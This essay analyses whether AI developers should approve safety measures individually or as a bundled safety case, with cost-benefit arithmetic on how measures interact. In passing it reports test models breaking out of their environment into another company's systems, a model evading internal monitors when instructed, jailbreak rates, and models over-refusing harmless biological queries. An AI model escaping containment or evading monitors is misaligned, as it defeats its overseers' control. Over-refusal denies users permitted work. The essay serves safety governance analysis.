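# Approving AI safety measures one at a time or as a bundled safety case

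## How AI safeguards come up for approval

A safeguard, or measure, is anything a developer does to lower the risk from an AI system. Developers of the most advanced models use many at once, because the harms they worry about can happen in different ways. A user may get help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, a thief may copy the model, or the model may take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Every safeguard has drawbacks, so an authorised person or body has to decide whether to adopt it. This decision is called a sign-off. A developer can arrange its sign-offs in two ways, which can lead to different decisions on the same facts. It can take the measures one at a time, each on its merits, or it can put the whole set before one body as a package and ask whether the system is safe enough with everything in place.

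### The safeguards and what they cost

Developers build some safeguards into the model by filtering dangerous material out of its training data and training it to refuse certain requests. Most of the measures that come up for approval later operate outside the model.

A misuse classifier is a second, usually smaller model that scores a user's request, the main model's answer, or both, for signs of harm. The system blocks the answer if the score is above a set level. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives unusually full figures for one system that guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or about four in every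 thousand. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that both increases limited where Anthropic could practically use the system. Their replacement adds roughly 1% to computing costs and refuses about one harmless query in two thousand.

Part of that saving came from the order in which the pieces run. A classifier that judged request and answer together stopped more attacks than the first version, but needed 50% more computing. Cunningham and colleagues then put a screen that used little computing in front of it, so that only about a tenth of the traffic reached the classifier. The computing a measure needs can therefore depend on which other measures the developer has installed.

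An average refusal rate can also be low even when a few users are refused often. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of how AI models screen biological sequences, found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with nearly all the harmless sequences, but also with all the toxins. Although these figures do not isolate the effect of any single safeguard, they suggest that biologists may be wrongly refused far more often than the general public.

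Account checks let the developer control who may use the model and for what. The developer may verify identities, limit the riskiest abilities to vetted customers, or release a new model to a small group and widen access in stages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes in its report on such measures that identity checks reduce users' privacy and tight access hinders legitimate research. Staged release also makes customers in the later stages wait.

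Usage monitoring addresses problems that blocking a single answer cannot, such as a harmful project spread over many innocent-looking requests, or a model that strays from its task while using software tools. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (computing used to run trained models) that it covers, though this varies widely between kinds of work. The company said it would not bill customers for this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases better than software, at least for now, but they are slow and must read what users wrote.

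Weight security protects the model from theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's other safeguards. Developers encrypt saved copies, restrict network connections and reduce the number of people and programs with permanent access. Many of the same controls also keep a model under test from reaching systems it should not touch. OpenAI tightened these controls after July 2026, when models it was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The work took substantial engineering and brought significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Many training and evaluation jobs had to wait until staff could move them to the new environments.

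Incident response is the plan and staff for handling problems that get past other safeguards. At OpenAI, a team that receives an alert of a likely serious violation should pause the activity unless it can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. False alarms therefore take up working time, and real incidents are far more disruptive and expensive. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports outside experts' estimates that the computing for the Hugging Face investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. That was in addition to the two weeks the company went without reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models.

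These drawbacks have no common unit. A finance department can price computing, but it has no obvious way to convert a biologist's refused request or a three-week delay into dollars. The benefits are even harder to estimate, because the harms that safeguards are meant to prevent are rare and most of the worst have never happened.

### One proposal, one signature

Companies usually consider safeguards one at a time. For example, a safety engineer notices that nobody logs a certain kind of tool use, or a product team hears that children are getting around an age limit. The team proposes one fix, with a guess at what it will achieve and cost, to a manager who has a budget and a launch date. If the manager refuses, the system stays as it was, and the next proposal starts from there.

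*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how a developer would choose safety measures if it chose well. The developer is willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, which the essay calls its safety budget. Within that limit, it adopts the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. The essay acknowledges that developers often don't choose this way. A developer under pressure from its own staff, outside assessors or a regulator may adopt whatever satisfies them, and their view of what matters can be quite different from a careful estimate of the risk.

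Actual decisions can be much rougher. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that they were told the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously. The report does not establish that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in, but it does show that the executives weighed the request against a release date.

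Court papers in New Mexico describe a comparable episode at Meta. Internal documents in the case indicate that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that he allegedly turned down parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off". The state's attorney general brought the suit, so these documents are one side's selection.

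An earlier Redwood essay, *Ten people on the inside*, describes a very bleak version of the arrangement, in which ten employees worry about AI safety at a company that mostly does not. They may install any measure that uses little computing (the essay supposes 3% of the company's total), but the company rolls back measures that make other people's work harder. Some readers found even this too hopeful. One guessed 0.3% of computing and objected that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's work unaffected, except possibly after-the-fact monitoring of the company's own AI use. If that reader is right, almost every safeguard has an opponent inside the company from the day someone proposes it.

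### One document, one review

Aviation, nuclear power and several other dangerous industries often rely on a single document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer's staff write it before a major decision, and reviewers inside or outside the company look for flaws in it. It then goes to the decision-makers, who may be the company's leadership or, in some industries, a regulator that also does the reviewing. Everyone starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Test results or a checklist of good practices are not enough, because the developer must also explain why the evidence shows that the system is safe.

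Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and the risk acceptance criterion is the rule that says when that risk is low enough to go ahead. In a sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the criterion at a yearly chance of one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. *Ten people on the inside* gives a much looser criterion for a cautious developer, under which the chance that its AI systems escape in the first year of use must be below 1%, and below 5% if a model tries hard to defeat the safety measures. The two numbers measure different things, since an escape need not kill anyone. Still, a package that passes easily under one criterion could fail badly under another, so the reviewers have to know which applies before they open the document.

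AI developers have moved part of the way towards this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers now test safeguards together as well as individually, because safeguards that work alone can leave gaps when combined. Some have also begun to describe all their safeguards in one place. Anthropic, for instance, published a report on its Claude 4 model that covers how the safeguards are designed, why the remaining risk is thought to be low enough, and what conditions must be met to keep the safeguards effective.

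A reader who sees all the safeguards together can notice things that a single proposal would leave out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model illustrates this, though it is a short launch summary and much less than a safety case. It reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, and that OpenAI monitors all of the model's tool use in the released product, which takes significant computing power. It also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning, which the monitors rely on, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. The value of the monitoring depends on all of these facts, but a manager who saw only the monitoring proposal might have learned only how much computing power it needs.

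In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) call it narrow bracketing when a person makes each choice in isolation, and broad bracketing when the person weighs the consequences of all the choices together. They conclude that broad bracketing generally leads to better results and that people often fail to do it even when they could. They also argue that narrow bracketing is better in some situations.

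Bracketing is a matter of how people think, so the paperwork does not automatically determine it. A manager who signs measures one by one can keep a list of everything on offer and judge each with the others in mind. A review board with a complete safety case can still go through the safeguards line by line and never consider them as a set. But separate sign-off makes narrow bracketing easy, while a single document at least lets the reader see the rest of the package.

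### Adopting a measure, judging a package, releasing a model

People in these discussions often answer a different question from the one somebody asked. There are three in play.

Deciding whether to adopt a safety measure means comparing the system with and without it, then weighing the difference against the measure's cost. A measure can therefore be worth adopting for a system that is far from safe, or not worth adopting for a system that is safe.

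A package of measures is sufficient if the residual risk meets the acceptance criterion. In its simplest form, this test does not include the cost of the measures. The result doesn't show the developer what to add to a package that fails, or whether a package that passes would still pass with one measure fewer.

Deciding whether to release the model involves much more, including what the model is good for, what rivals are doing, and whether a smaller release would be enough. Leaders may hold back a model whose package is sufficient or, if nobody stops them, release one whose package is not. They face a similar decision before a large training run. In August 2026, OpenAI was adopting new safeguards at considerable expense but kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold because it wanted more evidence.

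It is easy to recognise when people answer the wrong question. Some reject a classifier because it "won't make the model safe", but a classifier that isn't sufficient may still be well worth having. Others keep every item in a package because "the package passed review", though that only addresses whether the package as a whole is sufficient. According to the employees, OpenAI's executives responded to a request about monitoring with an answer about the release date.

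### Two opposite suspicions

A developer that approves safety measures one at a time may reject several that would be worth adopting together. For example, it might turn down better logging in March because it would rarely catch anything, a stricter identity check in May because determined attackers would get round it, and a slower rollout in July because two extra weeks seem too short to matter. Each reason is sensible, but the three measures together might have lowered the risk enough that the same managers would gladly have thought the expense worthwhile. If this happens often, the company can end up poorly protected even though nobody decided that it should be.

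Bundling has the opposite problem, because it can let through measures that do little. Suppose reviewers pass a package because a strong classifier and well-guarded weights bring the residual risk under the criterion. The package may also include a dozen measures that do almost nothing, and since the total passes, reviewers have little reason to ask about them. Redwood Research warns of a similar problem, that a company's motivation to reduce risk, or to be seen reducing it, will be wasted on "safety theater". These measures still use computing power and take engineers away from safeguards that would do more. Some will also turn away the biologist with the harmless sequence.

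## When separate approval gives the wrong answer

A manager might reject better logging, a stricter identity check and a slower rollout, each because it achieves too little to justify its drawbacks. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the benefits and drawbacks of the three combine, which a short calculation can settle in many cases.

The arithmetic assumes that someone has expressed harms and costs in one unit, such as millions of dollars a year, which is rarely possible for real safeguards. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Let b(S) be the expected harm that a set of measures S avoids compared with the present situation, and let c(S) be the cost of the set. A set passes a cost-benefit test if b(S) is greater than c(S). Its net benefit is b(S) − c(S), and the best set is the one with the largest net benefit.

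### Why bad bargains usually stay bad together

The added-first benefit of a measure is the harm it avoids when the developer adds only that measure to the present situation, written b(1) for measure 1, b(2) for measure 2, and so on. Benefits are additive if a set of measures avoids harm equal to the sum of its members' added-first benefits, sub-additive if it avoids less, and super-additive if it avoids more.

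Take n measures whose benefits are additive or sub-additive and whose costs simply add up, and suppose that every one of them fails the cost-benefit test alone. Then:

b(S) ≤ b(1) + b(2) + … + b(n) < c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n) = c(S)

When benefits are additive or sub-additive, the package's benefit b(S) is at most the sum of the measures' separate benefits. Each of the n measures fails on its own, with b(i) < c(i), so that sum is less than the sum of their costs. Because costs add, the sum of the costs is c(S). So b(S) is less than c(S) and the package fails as well, which means a company that rejected these measures one by one lost nothing by doing so.

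The proof holds even if the measures aren't independent, including when they interfere with each other and cost more together than apart. So there are few ways for a package to pass when each of its measures fails alone. The combined benefit may exceed the sum of the separate benefits, the measures may cost less together, or the managers may have used a test other than comparing costs with benefits. Anyone who complains that a company rejected good safeguards by judging them one at a time should be able to point to one of these, or to a mistake in the estimates.

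Mathematicians usually work with a stricter condition called submodularity. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes it as diminishing returns, where adding an element to a small set helps more than adding it to a larger one. *Regularized Non-monotone Submodular Maximization* (2021) defines it formally as f(A) + f(B) ≥ f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B) for any two sets A and B, where A ∪ B contains everything in either set and A ∩ B only what is in both. If A and B have no members in common, and doing nothing achieves nothing, the last term is zero, which leaves f(A) + f(B) ≥ f(A ∪ B). Splitting off one measure at a time then gives the sub-additivity that the proof needs.

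Under diminishing returns, other measures can reduce what a measure achieves but never increase it, so a measure that fails when judged against the present situation will also fail when combined with any others. Reviewing measures one at a time can therefore lead to wrong approvals but not to wrong rejections.

### Passing alone and losing together

Suppose the expected harm is 100 and three measures each stop 30% of the harm that reaches them. The first lets through 70, the second 49, and the third 34.3. Together they avoid 65.7, less than the 90 estimated by adding up three separate proposals.

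Suppose each measure costs 25. Each passes on its own because its benefit is 30. But all three together cost 75 and have a benefit of only 65.7, so the company is 9.3 worse off than if it had done nothing. Any two cost 50 and have a benefit of 51, which is barely worthwhile. The best choice is any one measure, with a net benefit of 5. If three managers each approve a different measure, all judged against the same starting point, the result is bad even though each manager's arithmetic is correct.

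Medicine has a close counterpart. Dakin and Gray (2018), in *Decision Making for Healthcare Resource Allocation*, considered statins, which lower cholesterol, and antihypertensives, which lower blood pressure. In their example, a statin costs £13,541 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. An antihypertensive costs £16,119 per QALY. Each figure compares taking the drug with not taking it. A health service that pays up to £20,000 per QALY would approve both drugs if it assessed them separately. But both cut the rate of heart attacks and strokes by a percentage, so a patient whose rate the statin has already lowered gains much less from the antihypertensive. Adding it costs £54,760 per extra QALY, so the statin alone is the best choice. Dakin and Gray note that NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the English health service, made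 its decisions on the two kinds of drug separately.

They also state that an interaction matters only if it is larger than the measure's own net benefit and has the opposite sign. In the three-filter example, two filters together avoid 51 instead of 60, an interaction of −9. This turns the second filter's net benefit of 5 when judged alone into a loss of 4. If each filter had cost 15, the second would still have had a net benefit of 6 after the same interaction, and approving the first two separately would have done no harm.

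### Benefits that appear only in combination

Now suppose an attacker can do the same damage, again 100, by either of two routes, and closing each route costs 30. Closing only one avoids no damage, because the attacker will use the other. Closing both avoids all 100. A manager who sees either proposal alone has to reject it, since it would cost 30 and avoid nothing, but a manager who sees both should accept them, since together they cost 60 and avoid 100. In this case, the company loses a net benefit of 40 if the proposals are refused separately.

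This can happen even if only some attackers switch. Suppose each of two routes accounts for 50 of 100 units of harm, and some attackers move to the other route when theirs is closed. Closing one route avoids 50 units if nobody moves and 30 if two in five do. If more than two in five move, a closure that costs 30 fails when assessed alone, even though closing both routes still avoids all 100. It is therefore worth estimating how many attackers would switch before rejecting a measure because determined people will get round it. Their ability to get round it may be a good reason to close the other route too.

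Super-additive benefits can also arise when one measure provides something another depends on. Dakin and Gray give the example of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that suits only some patients, and the test that identifies them. The test is useless if nobody will treat the patients it identifies, while the drug does more good, or costs less, when doctors use the test. A monitoring system that raises alerts and a team that answers them depend on each other in much the same way.

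Economists call such measures complements. Two activities are complements if doing more of one raises the marginal benefit of the other, and substitutes if it lowers it (Siggelkow, 2002, *Misperceiving Interactions Among Complements and Substitutes*). Much of the theory comes from work on how firms reorganise, above all by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, whose *Complementarities and fit strategy, structure, and organizational change in manufacturing* (1995) dealt with factories. They warn that changing a few elements of a strongly complementary system at a time may miss most of the gain and "may even have negative payoffs" (quoted in Klein, 2012, *Complementaries in the Age of the App*).

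Siggelkow describes this happening at the clothing maker Liz Claiborne. In the early 1990s the company let shops reorder individual items and promised delivery within two weeks, but changed nothing else. Its contract manufacturers in the Far East could not produce to order, and it had invested little in information technology. Stock piled up and the company had to write much of it off. The managers made an adoption error among complements by approving one change whose value depended on other things they didn't have.

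*Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, a study of European firms between 1992 and 1996, found that piecemeal changes, except those in information technology, brought little improvement in performance, while firms that adopted the full set of new practices performed well. This association may not be causal, because successful firms may have had more money to spend on reorganising.

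Siggelkow's formal model suggests that misjudging complements generally does more harm than misjudging substitutes. When a manager does too little of one activity, a substitute for it becomes more valuable, and doing more of the substitute makes up part of the loss. A complement, by contrast, becomes less valuable, so the manager does less of that as well. Siggelkow concludes that firms should spend more on studying interactions among complements. For a safety team with limited time, this is a reason to look for alternative routes before worrying about overlapping filters.

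The word "synergy" needs care, however, because measures can have a remarkable joint effect and still be sub-additive. *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for a valve in the airlock of a nuclear power station. A calibration test cuts the valve's chance of failure to a tenth of its original value, and a sensor cuts it to a hundredth. If the two effects multiplied, both together would cut it to a thousandth, but in the paper's example they cut it to a ten-thousandth.

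In terms of harm avoided, though, the test removes 90% of the risk, the sensor 99%, and the pair 99.99%, far less than the 189% you get by adding the separate reductions. The test costs 30, the sensor 40 and the pair 60. If the expected harm from valve failure were 100, the test alone would have a net benefit of 60, the sensor alone 59 and the pair about 40. Having both is worthwhile only if the expected harm is above about 2,000. A nuclear accident may well be that bad, but the impressive ratio alone can't show that both are worth having, because that depends on the size of the harm.

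### Costs that several measures share

The limiting result also fails when measures are cheaper together. Suppose three measures need the same logging system, which costs 40. One finds stolen accounts, one finds customers who split a harmful project into small requests, and one finds models that misuse their tools. Each measure costs a further 5 and avoids 20 of a separate harm. The first team to make a proposal has to ask for 45 to avoid 20, so the manager refuses. The logging system is still unfunded, so the next two teams are refused for the same reason, even though all three measures together would cost 55 and avoid 60.

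Even two of the proposals together would fail here, at 40 against 50, so a manager who asks whether anyone else could use the logging system and finds one other team will still say no. The same person has to consider all three proposals together.

*Interpreting ALARP*, by Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, found the same pattern in safety arguments from several industries. The paper is about the British duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). One of its examples is a set of static analysis tools, which check software for faults without running it. The tools may be too expensive for the risk they remove from one system but worth buying for several.

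A company can also split up the benefits of a single measure. Suppose a measure costs 30 and avoids 20 of accidental harm and 20 of deliberate harm. The safety team and the security team each reject it because each counts only 20 of the 40 it avoids. Proceedings of a 2017 workshop at Sandia, an American national laboratory, raise this concern about nuclear power, where different specialists handle accidents, sabotage and the spread of weapons material. The proceedings argue that treating these separately at best overlooks measures that help with more than one of them, and at worst raises the overall risk because the measures conflict. In an example of such a conflict from Menon and colleagues, a precaution against fire on a submarine may make drowning more likely. A team that considered only fire risk would approve it.

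Choosing among options that share costs is surprisingly easy to do mathematically, though managers find it awkward. Rhys (1970), in *A Selection Problem of Shared Fixed Costs and Network Flows*, considered facilities that produce benefits only in combination and showed how to turn the choice among them into a network flow problem. A follow-up note, *On a Selection Problem*, solved it by finding the network's minimum cut, the set of links with the smallest total capacity whose removal splits the network in two.

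In the logging example, the network starts at a source with three pipes, one for each harm, each with a capacity of 20. Pipes of unlimited capacity lead from each harm to the two things needed to prevent it, the logging system and one of the three measures. A pipe with a capacity of 40 leads from the logging system to a drain, and a pipe with a capacity of 5 leads there from each measure. Cutting the three pipes at the source, with a total capacity of 60, represents doing nothing and suffering the harm. Cutting the four pipes at the drain, with a total capacity of 55, represents buying everything. Either cut separates the source from the drain, but 55 is the smallest total that does so, so buying everything is the best choice. Computers can find the smallest cut quickly even in large networks. *Selection, Provisioning, Shared Fixed Costs, Maximum Closure*, a survey of the work that followed,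 traces the problem to freight handling and open-pit mining.

### Measures too small to count

Some organisations use a materiality threshold, ignoring or rejecting any measure whose own effect falls below a set size. Suppose the threshold is a 5% cut in risk, and each of ten measures would cut the remaining risk by 4%. The organisation would refuse all ten, although together they would cut the risk by 33.5% (1 − 0.96^10).

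The costs here add, but the benefits are sub-additive, since the ten measures together reduce expected harm by 33.5%, not 40%. The limiting result still does not justify the refusals, because each measure passes a cost-benefit test. If the expected harm is 100, each measure alone avoids 4 at a cost of 1, and even the tenth, added after the other nine have reduced the harm, avoids about 2.8. A manager who compared benefits with costs would have approved all ten, separately or together, for a net benefit of 23.5. The threshold caused the refusals, so a developer that cannot easily assemble packages could fix the problem just as well by dropping the threshold.

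There is a decent reason for requiring a minimum effect size: reviews take time, and a 4% effect is hard to measure well. If each review cost 3, the ten measures would cost 40 in total and would no longer be worth it. But the better response is to review small measures in batches, or let engineers adopt cheap ones without a review, rather than reject them.

A percentage threshold also makes the answer depend on how people divide up the work. If an engineer writes up the ten measures as one "hardening programme", the programme easily passes the threshold. An eleventh measure that does nothing would also pass if the engineer included it.

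### The baseline changes the value of a measure

So far the starting point has mostly been the present situation, with none of the proposed measures in place. A company reviewing its existing safeguards starts with all of them in place. The natural figure to use then is a measure's added-last benefit, which is the harm it avoids when all the other measures are already in place. This is how much harm would increase if the company removed only that measure.

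Consider three independent layers of protection, each of which misses 10% of what reaches it and costs 2. With an expected harm of 100, the possibilities are:

| Layers in place | Harm left | Cost | Harm left plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Two | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Three | 0.1 | 6 | 6.1 |

Two layers are best. Each of the three layers has a benefit of 90 if added first but only 0.9 if added last, because the other two would let through just 1 without it. Both figures are correct, but neither is a layer's general value, because the benefit depends on which other layers are in place.

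Suppose the finance department asks the owners of all three layers to justify their budgets on the same day. Removing any one layer would add 0.9 to the harm and save 2, so the department drops all three, and the harm goes back to 100. If the department instead drops one layer and then asks again, removing either of the remaining two would raise the harm from 1 to 10, a loss of 9 for a saving of 2. The department therefore keeps both, which is the best set.

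A board that asked only whether the whole package was worth having would make a much smaller mistake in the other direction. It would approve all three layers because together they avoid 99.9 for 6, even though the third layer costs 2 and avoids only 0.9. To catch this, the board has to compare the package with and without the layer, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines* (2004) require for optional parts of a rule. But it must then update the package before testing the next layer.

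With diminishing returns, a measure's benefit always lies between its added-last benefit and its added-first benefit, whatever else the company adopts. The company can therefore reject a measure whose added-first benefit is below its cost, or accept one whose added-last benefit is above its cost, without looking at the other measures. Only the measures in between need a joint decision.

Under increasing returns, which mathematicians call supermodularity, the limits are reversed. A measure that passes when added first will pass in any combination, and one that fails when added last will fail in any combination. If every measure in a package fails when added last, the package also fails. Someone who knows which way the measures interact can therefore sort ten of them with 21 estimates: ten for the measures alone, one for the full package, and ten for the package with one measure missing.

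This sorting can fail when a set contains both kinds of interaction. In the example of the attacker with two routes, suppose there are two rival ways to close the second route, each at a cost of 30. Either one prevents no harm when added first, because the first route is still open, or when added last, because its rival has already closed the second route. Yet the best choice is to close the first route and use one of the rivals. Safeguards in a layered defence will often interact this way when an attacker can go round it, but testing is needed to find out how strongly real AI safeguards depend on each other.

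### Ways to run the review

A developer could judge each measure alone against the present situation. It could add measures one at a time, adopting the one with the largest net benefit and then reassessing the others with that one in place. It could start with the full package and remove measures one at a time, dropping the one whose removal brings the largest net benefit and then reassessing the rest. Or it could compare every possible set of measures, including the empty set.

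A developer with ten measures needs ten comparisons to judge each alone, and at most 55 if it adds or removes one at a time. Checking every possible combination means comparing 1,024 sets, because each measure is either in or out. With twenty measures, there are more than a million sets.

The table shows what each procedure would choose in the examples above and in two new ones, with the net benefit in brackets. In the first new example, closing each of the attacker's two routes costs 60 instead of 30. In the second, three measures overlap. If the units of harm are numbered from 1 to 100, measure A stops units 21 to 80, B stops 1 to 50 and C stops 51 to 100. Each measure costs 25.

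| Example | Each alone | Add one at a time | Remove one at a time | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 30% filters, cost 25 each | All three (−9.3) | One (+5) | One (+5) | One (+5) |
| Three strong layers, cost 2 each | All three (+93.9) | Two (+95) | Two (+95) | Two (+95) |
| Two routes, cost 30 each | Neither (0) | Neither (0) | Both (+40) | Both (+40) |
| Shared logging system | None (0) | None (0) | All three (+5) | All three (+5) |
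| Two routes, cost 60 each | Neither (0) | Neither (0) | Both (−20) | Neither (0) |
| Overlapping A, B and C | All three (+25) | A (+35) | B and C (+50) | B and C (+50) |

Judging each measure alone leads to both kinds of error. Adding measures one at a time prevents the worst of the over-adoption, because each new measure is judged by what it adds to those already in place. It doesn't help with two routes or a shared logging system, because no single measure is worth adopting first. It can also lead the developer to choose the wrong measure. In the overlapping example, A is the best single choice, and once the developer has it, neither B nor C is worth adding.

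Considering the removal of one measure at a time can preserve measures that work only in combination, but it can also preserve them when together they cost more than the harm they prevent. With both routes closed at a cost of 60 each, reopening one would save 60 but bring back the full 100 of harm, so the company keeps both closed. It therefore spends 120 to avoid 100 of harm. Comparing the whole package with having no measures would reveal the loss.

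The order in which a reviewer removes measures also matters. In the overlapping example, A adds nothing once B and C are in place, so a reviewer who drops A first keeps the best set, B and C, with a net benefit of 50. A reviewer who starts with B finds that it stops only 20 that the others miss, at a cost of 25, and drops it, then drops C for the same reason. That leaves A alone, with a net benefit of 35.

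Mathematicians call the adding procedure the greedy algorithm, and they have worked out how far wrong it can go. *Greed is Still Good* (2018) cites the classic result that, when choosing a fixed number of items with diminishing returns, the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible benefit. That result ignores differences in cost. *An Efficient Framework for Balancing Submodularity and Cost* (Nikolakaki, Ene and Terzi, 2020) studies the harder problem a developer faces, maximising benefit minus cost, and finds simple variants of the greedy algorithm that have their own guarantees. *Regularized Unconstrained Weakly Submodular Maximization* (2024) addresses the same problem for benefits that only roughly show diminishing returns. These results are of little help to a developer with two routes to close, because the greedy algorithm never adds a first measure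 in that case.

The World Health Organization uses a version of the adding procedure. According to *Methods for the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Interventions for Priority Setting*, its analysts first compare each treatment with a "null", then build a package by starting with the most cost-effective treatment and choosing the best addition at each step. Dakin and Gray explain that the null is an imagined situation without any of the treatments in the group. Using it means that the treatments a country already has don't determine which ones look worthwhile. Where two treatments affect the same rate of disease or death, the analysts multiply their effects, as in the example of the three filters.

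Nuclear engineers often reduce risk by improving the component that contributes most to it, then moving on to the next. Mancuso and colleagues list difficulties with this method. The only remedy for the worst component may be very expensive when several cheap remedies elsewhere would reduce risk more. The same component may also come up again later, and the engineers then have to know whether a second remedy will work as well on top of the first as it would have alone. *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems* (2017) proposes searching instead for the combination of measures that leaves the least risk at each level of spending. In the airlock example, this left considerably less risk than the component-by-component method at the same cost. However, the airlock was one small system whose failure paths engineers had already mapped, and few AI developers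 could map the failure paths of their own systems comparably well.

Dakin and Gray argue that joint evaluation, unlike separate evaluation, is always correct, since judging unrelated treatments together only takes longer. They don't recommend judging everything together, because the number of combinations would make reviews slow and expensive. A reviewer can ignore an interaction if it is small compared with the net benefits, or if it involves a measure so good or so poor that nothing could change the verdict. The reviewer can decide on such a measure first and take that decision as given when judging the doubtful ones.

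They also suggest working backwards along a patient's path. A health service can settle the best treatment for each stage of cervical cancer before deciding how much to spend on screening, because the value of finding a cancer depends on what doctors will do about it. The treatment decision doesn't depend on screening in the same way, provided that patients at a given stage are alike however doctors found their cancer. Similarly, a developer would decide how to respond to alerts before deciding how many to generate. When each decision depends on the other, as with a drug and the test for it, the reviewer has to consider them together.

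Researchers have long known about the general problem. *Bounds in Tree-Based Approaches to Generate Project Portfolios* dates the first studies of interacting projects to 1963, and *Capital Budgeting of Interrelated Projects*, an early survey, calls such interactions important and generally neglected. *Economic Models for R and D Project Selection* points out part of the difficulty, which is that people find it hard to estimate an interaction directly. Dakin and Gray reply that the decision can't be delayed, and that a plausible guess is better than assuming an interaction of zero.

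Companies have mostly assumed that their projects don't affect each other's value. Siggelkow reports that they commonly ranked research projects by a single figure, such as expected profit in today's money, and funded them from the top down until the budget ran out. A carmaker that did this could reject a fuel-saving but noisy transmission without noticing that another team was working on a quieter exhaust. Managers kept ignoring available methods that would have accounted for such connections.

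## What people and committees do when a decision is split up

The arithmetic so far assumes that the manager adds up harms and costs correctly. Economists and psychologists have tested how people decide when one choice comes in several parts, and most of their subjects decided each part without considering the others. The subjects were students, survey respondents and online workers, and the sums of money were usually small or hypothetical. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on safety boards or managers at AI companies, so the results may not apply to them if approving a safeguard differs too much from the choices in these experiments.

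### Two sensible choices, one bad pair

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 150 students two decisions on the same questionnaire and told them to examine both before answering. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the students, 84% took the sure gain, 87% chose the gamble over the sure loss, and 73% did both.

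Together, those two choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. A student who did the opposite, gambling on the gain and accepting the sure loss, would have had a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That pair is $10 better whether the gamble succeeds or fails, but only 3% chose it. Economists call the worse pair dominated, because no attitude to risk can justify it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined odds and amounts for each pair, all 86 chose the better one.

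The money in that experiment was imaginary. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated it with real payments at about a hundredth of the scale, and 28% of subjects chose the dominated pair. With large imaginary sums, about 60% did, both in the laboratory and in a survey of the American public. When people saw the combinations already added up, the share fell to 0% in the laboratory and 6% in the survey. Better-educated people did no better. In another of their problems, 29% still chose a dominated pair when the combinations were added up, down from 50%, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they don't understand why.

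They also proved that almost anyone who judges bets separately can make this mistake. Suppose a woman would give up to $10 of expected winnings to avoid a particular gamble, but nothing to avoid the same gamble with every payoff $1,000 lower. If someone offers her certainty for $9 in the first case and for $1 in the second, she will buy it at $9 and refuse it at $1. If she had refused it at $9 and bought it at $1, she would have faced the same risk and kept $8 more. The only people safe from this mistake are those who would pay the same to avoid a gamble after all its payoffs rise or fall by any equal amount. A company could make a similar mistake by spending heavily to remove the last doubt about one harm while refusing a cheap measure against an equally large uncertainty about another.

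*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) extends the theory to people who consider some of their decisions together and others apart. Grouping only some decisions doesn't rule out dominated choices, but larger groups of decisions make them easier to avoid. A developer that can't review everything at once may still gain by reviewing related measures together, such as all its misuse safeguards.

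### How common narrow bracketing is

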